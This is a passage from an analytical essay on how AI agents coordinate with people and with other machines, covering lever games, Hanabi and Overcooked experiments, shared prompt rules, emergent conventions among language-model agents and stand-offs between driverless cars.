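Mistaking a machine for a person also loses more (0.9) than mistaking a person for a machine (0.42). Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in human judges in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Participants played 50 rounds of a game in which one player describes an abstract figure and the other has to find it in a grid. Their partner was either another participant or GPT-5, and they were not told which. Afterwards, 83% of those who had played with GPT-5 believed their partner was an AI, as did 12% of those who had played with a person.

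An agent this accurate before choosing a lever would earn about 0.65 by following its judgement. But in a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to write short, humanlike descriptions, and 59% of its partners took it for a person. With that error rate, following the judgement would earn only 0.45, less than always pulling the 0.9 lever. These participants also had 50 rounds of evidence, which an agent doesn't have before its first move.

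### When two recognising agents meet

The calculation above assumes that a machine partner always pulls the 0.9 lever. A partner that is itself trying to recognise people will sometimes pull the red one. If two such agents judge each other independently, and each is right with probability a, they both pull the 0.9 lever with probability a² and both pull the red lever with probability (1 − a)². Otherwise only one of them makes a mistake, and they fail to match. Their average payoff is

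0.9a² + (1 − a)².

With a = 0.9, this is 0.74. One such agent would earn 0.81 with an invariant machine, and two invariant machines earn 0.9 together. If every machine follows such a signal and half the partners are people, the signal must be right 76% of the time, not 68%, before the machines earn more on average than if they all ignored it.

The loss arises when the two agents judge differently. If both relied on the same public signal of whether the pair included a person, a false alarm would make both choose the red lever, and they would still match.

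### Precedents

Partners who meet repeatedly can learn to coordinate even if they share no labels. In *Learning How to Cooperate*, Crawford and Haller (1990) worked out how players with identical preferences should do this. The players must treat options alike until something in the game or its history sets one apart.

With ten equal levers, two players match in the first round one time in ten. If they do, that lever is the only one both have pulled, which gives them a precedent they can use as a focal point in later rounds.

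Players can also use a mismatch to coordinate. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) describes Crawford and Haller's solution for three options. If the players choose different options in the first round, both switch to the one neither chose and stay with it. With two options, a mismatch doesn't distinguish one option from the other, so the players must keep randomising until they match. Players therefore average fewer mismatched rounds with three options (2/3) than with two (1), although their first choices are less likely to match.

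With ten levers, players who mismatch can limit themselves to the two levers they have just pulled. Each randomly keeps their own lever or switches to their partner's, so they have a 50% chance of matching in each later round. On average, they mismatch 1.8 times before they settle on a lever.

In a long game, this can make the 0.9 lever the worse choice. Two players who use the same method on the nine full-value levers mismatch about 1.78 times on average and then earn 1 in every round. Two who always pull the 0.9 lever earn 0.9 per round, so from 18 rounds on they earn less in total. Crawford and Haller likewise give examples in which players sometimes choose inferior options early, hoping to create a useful precedent.

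Goyal and Janssen object that a precedent does not determine how players should continue. With two options, players would stay matched if both repeated their choice or if both alternated. Treutlein and colleagues later found the same tie in other-play. The problem disappears with three options, because after a match players cannot tell the other two apart, so only repeating is safe. It returns in most larger games. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need an existing convention to create a new one. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that a shared preference for simple rules could serve as that convention, since it would favour repeating.

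### A first move that earns and informs

An agent that already knows something about its possible partners can learn faster. Suppose it plays the red-lever game twice with the same partner and finds out after the first round only whether they matched. Invariant machines pull the 0.9 lever in both rounds, while people choose afresh each round, in the same proportions as before.

If the agent starts with the 0.9 lever and fails to match, its partner must be a person, and the agent should switch to red. If it matches, the partner is a machine with probability 5/6, and the agent should stay with the 0.9 lever. Starting with red is less informative, because after a mismatch the partner could be a machine or one of the 40% of people who pull another lever.

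| Plan when half the partners are people | First round | Second round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.9 lever both times | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| The 0.9 lever, then red after a mismatch | 0.54 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| Red, then the 0.9 lever after a mismatch | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| The best lever for a known type | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

One round of play gives the agent 80% of the value of knowing whether its partner is human or artificial, because 80% of people reveal that they are human by not pulling the 0.9 lever. If the game continues, the agent can keep pulling the 0.9 lever until the first mismatch and pull the red lever from then on. Over any number of rounds, it earns at most 0.26 less in total than an agent that knew the partner's type from the start.

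An agent can also benefit from choosing a lever that earns less in the first round if it gains useful information. Starting with the 0.9 lever earns 1.8 − 1.104p over the two rounds, and starting with red earns 0.9 + 0.132p, provided p is below about 0.84. The 0.9 lever is therefore the better first choice when people make up less than 73% of partners, compared with 68% in a single round. At p = 0.7, the agent gives up 0.02 in the first round to gain 0.06 in the second.

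### Training an agent to adapt

In this example, the agent knows how each type of partner behaves, but an agent that rules out its partner's actual behaviour may never learn it. Goyal and Janssen describe a player who is certain that the partner will eventually switch from R to L, and who thinks in every round that the partner has probably already switched. This player keeps choosing L and so never matches a partner who always chooses R.

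Agents trained with too few partners have a similar problem. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, address it by renaming the options at random in each training episode, so that the agent plays with relabelled versions of its training partners. Other-play also renames options at random, but it trains both players together, so they learn to avoid arbitrary conventions. Hammond and colleagues instead use partners that are already trained and keep their conventions, so the agent has to learn to respond to them.

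Hammond and colleagues tested the method with ten equal levers over two rounds, letting players see which lever their partner had pulled in the first. They trained agents with five partners, each of which always pulled its own lever, then tested them with ten partners that covered all ten levers.

An agent trained without relabelling scored 1.2 with its training partners, because it guessed right one time in five in the first round and always matched in the second. In the test it scored 0.6, because it did not follow the five partners whose levers it had never seen anyone pull. The agent trained with relabelling scored 1.1 in both settings, which was 0.1 lower with training partners and 0.5 higher in the test. It had one chance in ten of matching in the first round and always matched in the second.

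In Hanabi, where the relabelling swaps colours, Hammond and colleagues trained agents with six partners from one self-play method, then tested them with new partners from the same method. Relabelling raised the average score from 13.09 to 15.40 with partners trained by the Simplified Action Decoder, and from 15.04 to 16.08 with partners trained by independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. With other-play partners, which already treat the colours alike, relabelling made no significant difference.

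Part of the gain came from avoiding colours rather than learning each partner's colour code. Agents trained with relabelling gave fewer colour hints, since an unfamiliar partner might misread them. They therefore did worse with partners trained by off-belief learning, which rely on colour hints for their literal information. Relabelling has a similar drawback with people, because an agent that sees every relabelling equally often has no reason to expect a person to choose red. It therefore loses the advantage of human labels in the first round. A designer could avoid this by relabelling only the machine partners.

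### Kitchens that require a new code

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), the cooking game that Benintendi and colleagues used, includes two kitchens that test adaptation directly. In these kitchens, only one agent sees which dish the customer wants, and the other has to cook it. The agents can signal by moving around or placing items on counters, but no signal has a built-in meaning. They find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can try a code and change it if the dish is wrong. As in the cat and dog game, a fixed code can't work reliably with strangers.

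The scores below are averages per game. They can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

| Agents | Simple kitchen: self-play | Simple kitchen: cross-play | Wide kitchen: self-play | Wide kitchen: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| Programs by GPT-5.6 Sol | 180 | 155 | 214 | 202 |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 172 | 168 | 209 | 120 |
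| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

Other-play agents did better with strangers than self-play agents did, but they still lost points on average. Gessler and colleagues tested whether agents failed only because strangers led them into unfamiliar situations. Training from more varied starting points raised the cross-play score from 59 to 140 in one kitchen of the original Overcooked, but the score reached only −55 and −12 in the two kitchens here. The agents evidently lacked a way to agree on a code.

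The programs come from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. Each language model was told to write a program that would do well with independently written partners. It had up to two hours to write and revise the program, and could test it only with a copy of that program. The models did not take part in the games, so any adaptation had to be in the code. Cross-play here means pairing programs from separate runs of the same model. Programs by five other models, most of them weaker, scored from 4 to 195 in these kitchens.

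The published code shows several ways of adapting. In one program by Claude Fable 5.1, the agent that sees the order stands on the left for one dish and on the right for the other, and never changes this signal. The cook weighs 17 hypotheses about what its partner's behaviour means, including that it means nothing, and updates them after deliveries. In another program by the same model, the agent that sees the order changes its signal if the pot stays empty for 20 steps or the cook adds the wrong ingredient.

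A program by GPT-6 Astra adapts in both roles. As the informed agent, it first uses labels to choose the marker whose position best fits the dish. It places the marker on a counter, watches which ingredient the cook adds, and tries another marker if that one fails. It reuses markers that worked. As the cook, it may treat a change of marker as a correction if food is already in the pot.

These examples show how programs can adapt, but not how much of their score comes from adapting. Programs written by similar models may also score well because they start with compatible guesses. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, at least for GPT-6 Astra, which couldn't name any of the benchmark's six kitchens when asked. All the partners were machines, so the scores are weak evidence of how quickly such a program would work out a code with a person.

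### When adaptation leaves the trade-off in place

Adaptation nearly removes the need to choose between labels and payoffs if the same partners play many rounds, early mistakes do little harm, and the partner keeps behaving in a way the agent can learn. It can't help in the first round, so it doesn't help an agent that meets each partner only once.

Large penalties for mismatches can outweigh the benefit of learning whether the partner is a person. Suppose that each mismatch with a person carries a penalty of 5 and a mismatch with a machine carries none. If half the partners are people and the game lasts two rounds, the agent should pull the red lever both times, even after a mismatch. Pulling the 0.9 lever would give clearer evidence of whether the partner is a person, but it fails with 80% of people, compared with 40% for the red lever. Because the agent always pulls red, it earns nothing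 with machines, just as it would if it couldn't adapt.

A partner who also adapts can undo the agent's correction. If a person pulls red while the agent pulls the 0.9 lever, and each then copies the other, they swap levers and fail again. In the two-round example, suppose a share w of people copy the agent after a mismatch, while the rest choose as before. Switching to red earns 0.6(1 − w), and staying with the 0.9 lever earns 0.9w + 0.18(1 − w). If more than about 32% of people copy, the agent should stay with the 0.9 lever.

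People also play differently with machines in longer games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 40% of people with a human partner copied the partner's last move, which was the most common strategy. Nobody did this with an AI partner, and 40% always cooperated instead. In Hanabi, *The Convention Gap* (2026) compares how often people's card plays failed with how often they would have failed if hints carried only their literal meaning. The difference was 26.2 percentage points with human partners and 16.4 with AI partners. So what an agent learns from watching people play together may not hold when it plays with them.

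The game with abstract figures gives the most direct evidence on whether people and language models adapt to each other. Each of ten figures came up five times, so partners could settle on names for them. Between the first and last ten rounds, accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people and from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 copies, but only from 54% to 70% when a person played with GPT-5. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 mostly described shapes. When GPT-5 described a figure to another copy, it reused more of the earlier wording if that wording had worked, but it showed no significant tendency to do so with people. The instructions to write like a person corrected this and raised accuracy somewhat, but Jones and colleagues still found a large gap between these pairs and pairs of people. The first experiment, in October 2025, used GPT-5 with low reasoning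 effort, so newer models may adapt better.

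## When all developers choose a rule at once

When all developers adopt the same rule, it also determines what many of an agent's partners do. In the red-lever game with invariant machines, an agent that switches alone from the 0.9 lever to the red one gains only if people make up more than 68% of its partners. If all the machines switch, they can also match each other on the red lever, so they may gain even when people make up a smaller share of partners.

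Hu and colleagues' case for other-play as a common rule assumes that the options have no labels. Designers who share labels with each other and with people could also agree to follow those labels.

### Comparing two common rules

Suppose all machines follow one of two rules. Under the 0.9 rule, they pull the 0.9 lever. Under the salience rule, they pull the lever they expect people to find most salient. As before, 60% of people pull the red lever (s = 0.6), 20% pull the 0.9 lever (u = 0.2), and v = 0.9.

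Two machines that follow the salience rule may still fail to match, because they may read the labels differently. They might receive the levers' names in different languages, for example, or in a different order. Let q be the probability that two such machines match. A machine then earns on average

ps + (1 − p)q under the salience rule, and
v(1 − p + pu) under the 0.9 rule.

If q is less than v, the salience rule is better when

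p > (v − q) / (v − q + s − vu).

When q = 0, the threshold is 0.68, the same as for a single agent, because an agent that switches alone matches no machines. When q = 0.5, close to the 52% agreement that Ballestero and colleagues found across pairs of language models, the threshold falls to 0.4/0.82, or about 0.49.

| Share of people (p) | All follow the 0.9 rule | All follow the salience rule | One machine leaves the 0.9 rule | One machine leaves the salience rule |
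|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.756 | 0.520 | 0.120 | 0.036 |
| 0.4 | 0.612 | 0.540 | 0.240 | 0.072 |
| 0.6 | 0.468 | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.108 |
| 0.8 | 0.324 | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.144 |

The last two columns show what a machine earns if it switches to the other rule while the rest stay put.

Developers can also try to raise q by agreeing on how to read labels. If q reaches 0.9, the salience rule does at least as well as the 0.9 rule at every p. When half the partners are people, raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.2 to each machine's average payoff.

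These figures assume that machines misread labels only when they meet each other. If they also misread labels when they meet people, the salience rule does worse. Suppose that each machine pulls the red lever 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other eight full-value levers at random. Two machines still match about half the time, but a machine matches a person only 43% of the time, down from 60%. The threshold for the common rule rises from 0.49 to 0.62.

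### How a worse rule can persist

When 60% of partners are people, machines that follow the 0.9 rule earn 0.468 each. They would earn 0.56 each if they all switched to the salience rule, but a machine that switched alone would earn only 0.36. Whenever people make up between about 49% and 68% of partners, machines would likewise gain by switching together but lose by switching alone.

The salience rule can also keep machines stuck with a lower payoff. When only 20% of partners are people, it earns 0.52, while the 0.9 rule would earn 0.756 if all machines used it. But a machine that switches back to the 0.9 lever on its own matches only the few people who pull it, and earns 0.036. In this example, no machine gains by being the only one to abandon the salience rule, whatever the share of people.

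Which rule the machines follow can therefore depend on history. If the first machines meet almost only people, their developers will choose the salience rule. As machines replace people, the 0.9 rule becomes better for everyone, but no developer gains by switching alone. Once all partners are machines, each machine earns 0.5 instead of 0.9. Machines that start out among other machines would stay with the 0.9 rule until people made up 68% of their partners.

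A large enough group of machines can gain by switching to the salience rule together. At p = 0.6, if a share k of the machines switches, its members earn 0.36 + 0.2k, which exceeds the original 0.468 once k is above 54%. If one developer builds the whole group and its machines always read labels the same way, they earn 0.36 + 0.4k, so k only needs to exceed 27%. A large developer may therefore gain by switching alone, while small developers would need to agree to switch together.

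The change can also spread from a smaller group. Once about 19% of the machines have switched, each of the others does better by switching too. The early switchers take a temporary loss, however, because every machine earns about 0.40 at that point, less than before the change began. Returning to the 0.9 rule at p = 0.2 takes a larger group, since 43% of the machines must switch before the rest do better by following.

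### A shared written rule

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in their language models' prompts. Their hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent should check whether a different signalling code would work just as well, and whether two players in the same position could swap roles. If so, it should choose another action.

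They tested the definition on nine small games, with each model playing a copy of itself. The definition lowered the rate of serious coordination failures in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The table gives results for five of the nine games, first without the definition and then with it.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: score | Grok 4.1 Fast: failures | GPT-5.2: score | GPT-5.2: failures |
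|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 53% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Original Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 → 8.22 | 23% → 5% | 8.92 → 7.64 | 10% → 18% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% | −13.0 → −13.7 | 10% → 10% |
| Ten rounds with five equal levers | 6.1 → 6.3 | 2% → 2% | 7.2 → 6.9 | 2% → 2% |

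Failure rates alone make the definition look better than it is. By that measure, both models improved in the ten-round signalling game, although their scores fell by 33 to 46 points. In this game, Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob which of two levers is correct. She can also reveal the lever, which earns 5 points for the round. Without the definition, the models could try a code, see whether it worked and keep it. With the definition, they revealed the lever every time and earned 50 points. Any first signal is arbitrary, since the opposite code would work just as well, so the definition kept the models from starting a code.

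In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row. A collapse subtracts 1,000 points and each turn subtracts 1. One agent has to go first, but the definition rules out roles that the agents could swap, so each may wait for the other. With the definition, Grok failed twice as often, but its average score improved greatly. There can't have been any collapses, because a single one in the 50 games would have lowered the average by about 20 points. The failures were slow crossings and stand-offs.

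Hayler and colleagues prefer agents that are excessively cautious in this way to agents that rely on private codes and fail badly. Whether they are right depends on the penalties for mistakes. Caution is clearly better on the bridge, but it gives up nearly half the available points in the signalling game, where one early mistake does little harm.

There is less evidence that a shared text helps models from different developers, which is where it would be most useful. In Cat and Dog, different models that chose their own moves consistently took the safe option once they had the definition. Among agents that wrote programs, the definition helped mainly in Cat and Dog and in the game with the red arrow, where it led them to choose the lever that paid 1.01.

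Hayler and colleagues also had software search for a better definition. It found a single sentence, about a third as long as the hand-written text, instructing agents to prefer actions that make sense to the partner under several interpretations and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. Grok did better with this version than with the hand-written one when it chose its own moves. Programs from different models improved modestly.

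Both definitions push agents towards the 0.9 rule, which is the wrong rule for all agents to share in the lever example once people make up more than 49% of partners. Developers could use the same method to agree on the salience rule instead, by telling every agent to choose what most people would choose and specifying how to read the labels.

### Conventions that form through play

Machines may also settle on a common rule without agreement between developers. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with groups of 24 language model agents. Their software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five meetings, but the prompt did not mention a larger group.

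With all four models tested, the whole group came to use the same letter, and with three of them this took about 15 rounds. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. So if machines keep meeting and remember what happened, the chance that two of them match, q, can rise from about one in ten to nearly one.

The agents weren't invariant, however. Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. The software shuffled the list for each agent, so a letter's position can't explain this. In a version with only Q and M, the agents chose both letters about equally often at first, but groups settled on M more often. The bias had appeared by an agent's third meeting. After two mismatches in which a Llama 3.1 agent had played M and then Q, it chose M 85% of the time. After two mismatches in which it had played Q and then M, it chose Q only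 45% of the time. A developer who tests one agent's first choice may therefore fail to predict which convention a group will adopt.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. Depending on the model and the letter, it took between 2% of the group (one agent out of 48) and 67%. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any such agents. For comparison, Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people in which the tipping point was about 25%.

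People in the lever game resemble these committed agents because they keep making the same choices whatever the machines do. If machines always made the best reply, they would abandon the 0.9 rule once people made up 68% of partners. The experiments suggest that real language models could change rules much earlier or later than this calculation implies, because the tipping points differed enormously even though both letters gave the same reward.

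These experiments provide less evidence about a partner mix that changes gradually. Each group contained copies of one model and no people, and the committed agents joined all at once. The models, which include Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying mixed groups of people and models next. Such groups may find it harder to agree, as people paired with GPT-5 did in the game with abstract figures.

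### Driverless cars in mixed traffic

Driverless cars share the road with people and with other driverless cars, often from other companies. FOX 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* lists six companies that were operating, testing or mapping in the city.

Traffic law sets which side of the road everyone drives on, much as an agreed way of reading labels raises q. A car trained on human driving would learn the local side from the data, but one trained only by self-play could settle on either side unless its designers built the law into the simulation. Human data is also incomplete, because it mostly shows how people respond to other people. In *First Robotaxi Triell* (2026), Herger argues that companies trained their cars to deal with human drivers, and that other driverless cars are unpredictable in different ways.

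In some situations, the two drivers need to do different things. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well with people, who tend to go ahead, but two cars that both keep yielding get stuck.

A simple calculation shows how this can persist. Suppose that people advance 90% of the time, and that a meeting goes well if exactly one driver advances. If every driverless car advances with probability x, its success rate is

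p(0.9 − 0.8x) + (1 − p) × 2x(1 − x).

Always yielding (x = 0) is the best common rule only if people make up at least 71% of partners. But when all the other driverless cars always yield, a single car gains by advancing only if people make up less than 56%. Between these values, all the cars would do better if they all sometimes advanced, but no car gains by being the first to do so. The calculation treats two cars advancing as no worse than two cars waiting. Since two advancing cars may crash, a realistic version would favour yielding more strongly.

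Reports of actual stand-offs are harder to interpret:

- On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco, according to ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). The company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* attributes the incident to light contact between two of the cars during a multi-point turn. The third could not get past.
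- In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab facing each other. Herger's post includes the video but does not explain how the stand-off ended. A user's post on the Chinese site 凤凰网, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), places it on a narrow street in Austin. It relies on the person filming, who said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab repeatedly tried to reverse.
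- In November 2026, a Cybercab in Austin got stuck between two Waymos. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, reports the passenger's account that one Waymo had turned into the wrong lane and met the Cybercab head-on.

Only the 2024 video clearly shows two cars that both yield. The San Francisco incident began with a collision and the November incident with a driving error, although in both cases the cars then failed to clear the blockage themselves. None of these reports shows how often stand-offs happen. Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that Waymo alone was providing about 500,000 trips a week in August 2026, so a few videos could reflect a very rare problem.

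Stand-offs between machines may still quickly become more common. If cars meet at random and a share m of them are driverless, both cars are driverless in m² of all meetings. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, such meetings would be a hundred times as frequent. The share that matters is the local one. Most drivers in San Francisco are people, but the three driverless cars on that dead-end street encountered only each other.

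Cars have an advantage over the agents in the lever game because they can often see what kind of partner they have met. Zoox's vehicle, for instance, is boxy and has no front or rear. If cars can recognise each other reliably, their developers can keep yielding to people and agree on a separate rule for meetings between machines, such as letting the car that is further into the narrow stretch go first. The share of people on the road would then affect how often each rule applies, but not which rule is best.

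## The price of ignoring human conventions in Hanabi and the hint–guess game

The thresholds in the lever game depended on invented numbers, such as the 60% of people who pull the red lever. Researchers have taken measurements in Hanabi and in the hint–guess game, a smaller task in which one player shows a card to point out another card.

To measure the price of invariance cleanly, an experiment needs two equally skilled policies, one invariant and one that uses human labels. Both must play with the same people and the same machines, which gives the four average scores needed to calculate the price for any mix of human and machine partners with the earlier formula. The two policies should do about equally well with copies of themselves, because a better player would score more with people even if labels were useless. The invariant policy should also be the best of its kind, because a poor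 one makes the price look too high. None of the experiments below meets all these conditions.

### Two early tests with people

In 2020, Hu and colleagues tested other-play with 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without any information about either. Two people played each deck, one with the other-play agent and one with the self-play agent, so neither agent could benefit from an easier deal.

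People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent (standard errors of about 1.2). The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and the self-play agent on three. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The averages include the points from those games, although the games would score zero under the published rules.

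The gap of 6.6 points shows that people play better with an invariant agent than with one that has arbitrary conventions. It doesn't measure how many points an agent loses by being invariant, because neither agent used human conventions. The test also showed that cross-play scores can be a poor guide to scores with people. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed.

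*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) compared an other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. SmartBot uses common human conventions, according to *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), so this comparison comes closer to measuring the effect of ignoring them. Their skill was also similar, with published self-play scores of 24.1 for the other-play agent and 23.0 for SmartBot.

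Twenty-nine adults each played three games with SmartBot and three with the other-play agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people clearly preferred SmartBot on almost every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* reports that participants found the other-play agent unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

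The test was too small to rule out a modest difference in scores. If single games vary as much as they did in the 2020 test, with a standard deviation of about 5.5 points, the difference between two averages of 87 games each has a standard error of about 0.8, so the test would usually miss a true difference of one point. More experienced participants scored higher with SmartBot, but this is weak evidence that knowing human conventions helped them, because the correlation was nearly as strong with the other-play agent (0.19 compared with 0.25).

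Siu and colleagues did not test the agents with machine partners, so their results give only two of the four scores. Both tests are also out of date, because newer agents do much better.

### Stand-ins for human players

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* replaces them with human proxies, agents trained to play as people do. Their training data come from hanab.live, a website where players follow a published set of rules called the H-group conventions. The proxies therefore represent people who have learned these conventions rather than casual players.

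To build the two-player proxies, the researchers first trained two networks to predict the next move in 101,096 human games. Networks that only imitate people tend to fail in unfamiliar situations, and these two scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. The researchers then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour. Zero scores almost disappeared, and average scores rose to 22.55 and 22.97.

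In human games held out of training, the person's move was the one the proxies rated most likely 63% of the time, and it was among their top two 82% of the time. Even a good imitation would not predict every move, because several are often reasonable. The researchers had not yet tested the proxies with people. A high score with a proxy shows that an agent can follow the conventions in the recorded games, but not how a person would react to that agent.

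On the challenge's first leaderboard, other-play averaged only 13.91 with the proxies. Off-belief learning, also without human data, scored 21.04. It trains agents at successive levels, and its leaderboard entry used level 4. Level 1 takes hints only at face value, and each later level learns to interpret the play of the level before.

### A hybrid of written conventions and self-play

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* reports scores with both machines and human proxies. The researchers gave language models a written description of the H-group's beginner conventions and asked for programs that play by them. The programs followed the conventions well but played worse than the best trained agents. GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 21.11 when paired with separately written programs of the same kind.

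The researchers then used the programs to guide the training of a neural network. Their hybrid method minimises

L = L_SP + λ × L_CE.

The first term, L_SP, falls as the network's self-play score rises. The second measures how far the network departs from the program's choices:

L_CE = −average of log π(program's move | what the player has seen).

At each turn, π is the probability that the network gives to the move the program would make. If π is 0.9, the turn adds about 0.11 to L_CE, and if π is 0.1, it adds about 2.3. Setting λ to 0.2 reduces these amounts to 0.02 and 0.46. The network therefore tends to choose the program's moves but can depart from them where this improves its self-play score enough.

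For the rest of training, the hybrid agents used strong entropy regularisation, which rewards unpredictable play. They therefore share a basic training method with the purely entropy-regularised agents, and the two have almost the same self-play score, which makes the comparison unusually good. Teams that lost all their lives scored zero.

| Agent | With itself | With a separately trained agent of its kind | With human proxies | With a bot that follows H-group rules |
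|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Strong entropy regularisation | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Hybrid guided by those programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

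With human proxies, the hybrid scored about ten points more than the entropy-regularised agent and about four more than the programs that guided it. A hybrid guided by Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 20.98 with the proxies, so the gain doesn't depend on one language model. The entropy-regularised agents coordinated almost perfectly with one another but did no better with the proxies than plain self-play agents.

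### How the scores change with the share of people

Imagine a graph with the share of people, p, along the bottom and the average score up the side. The line for entropy regularisation starts at 24.43, where all partners are machines, and falls steeply to 11.64, where all are people. The hybrid's line starts slightly lower, at 24.14, but falls only to 21.75. The lines cross where

24.43 − 12.79p = 24.14 − 2.39p,

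which gives p = 0.29/10.40, or about 0.03. The hybrid leads once people make up more than about 3% of partners. Allowing for sampling error, the crossing could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%.

| Share of people (p) | Hybrid | Strong entropy regularisation | Off-belief learning, level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.14 | 24.43 | 23.76 |
| 0.03 | 24.07 | 24.05 | 23.64 |
| 0.1 | 23.90 | 23.15 | 23.35 |
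| 0.5 | 22.95 | 18.04 | 21.73 |
| 1 | 21.75 | 11.64 | 19.70 |

Each line assumes that all the machines use that line's method, so the 3% threshold applies to developers who choose a method together. If one developer switches to the hybrid while all other machines keep using entropy regularisation, that developer needs to know how the hybrid scores with those machines. The appendices of *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* cover play between programs by different language models, but not between hybrids and the other trained agents.

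Let X be this missing score. Switching alone pays when

p > (24.43 − X) / (24.43 − X + 10.11).

If X were 20, people would have to make up more than 30% of partners. X could plausibly be lower, since the entropy-regularised agents scored 11.64 with the proxies and 4.41 with the bot that follows H-group rules. If their scores with the hybrid were similarly low, the threshold would be between 56% and 66%. In that case, with equal numbers of people and machines, all developers would gain by switching together but none would gain by switching alone, as in the lever game.

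The ten-point gap also overstates how much an agent must lose by ignoring human conventions. Level 4 of off-belief learning ignores them too, but it scores higher than entropy regularisation once people make up about 8% of partners. When all partners are people, it scores only about two points below the hybrid.

The challenge's leaderboard gives a similar estimate. An agent trained to play with an imitation of the full human dataset scored 22.59, about 1.6 points more than off-belief learning, which scored 21.04. Differences this small are hard to compare across studies, since the same off-belief method scored 19.70 in the later tests.

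### Does the gap come from ignoring colours?

An agent can lose points with people because it ignores labels, or because it doesn't know conventions that it could follow without them. In Hanabi, the known symmetries only swap colours. Positions in the hand aren't interchangeable, because players add new cards at one end, so a card's position shows how long the player has held it. An agent that is invariant to colour swaps can still use that information.

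Many human conventions use position. Under the H-group's beginner rules, a player normally discards the oldest card that no hint has pointed to. A hint that points to several cards is mainly about that oldest unhinted card if it is among them, and otherwise about the leftmost newly hinted card. Other rules protect 2s and 5s from being discarded. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* lists 12 of these conventions, and none gives a particular colour a special meaning.

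The human proxies can hardly prefer particular colours either, because the researchers randomly shuffled the colours when training them to imitate people. Suppose that a proxy h treats all colours exactly alike. If π is any policy and φ any rearrangement of the colours, then

J(φ(π), h) = J(φ(π), φ(h)) = J(π, h).

The first step holds because recolouring h changes nothing, and the second because recolouring both players leaves their score unchanged. All 120 recoloured versions of π therefore earn the same score with h. An agent that picks one of them at random before each game treats the colours alike and scores just as well as π, so ignoring colours loses no points with a proxy like h. The real proxies may have slight colour preferences, because shuffling encourages equal treatment but doesn't guarantee it. These preferences could hardly explain a ten-point gap.

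The scores also suggest that something other than colour explains the agents' results with the proxies. The entropy-regularised and off-belief agents must all treat colours nearly alike, since otherwise separate training runs would have settled on conflicting colour codes, yet their scores with the proxies range from 11.64 to 19.70.

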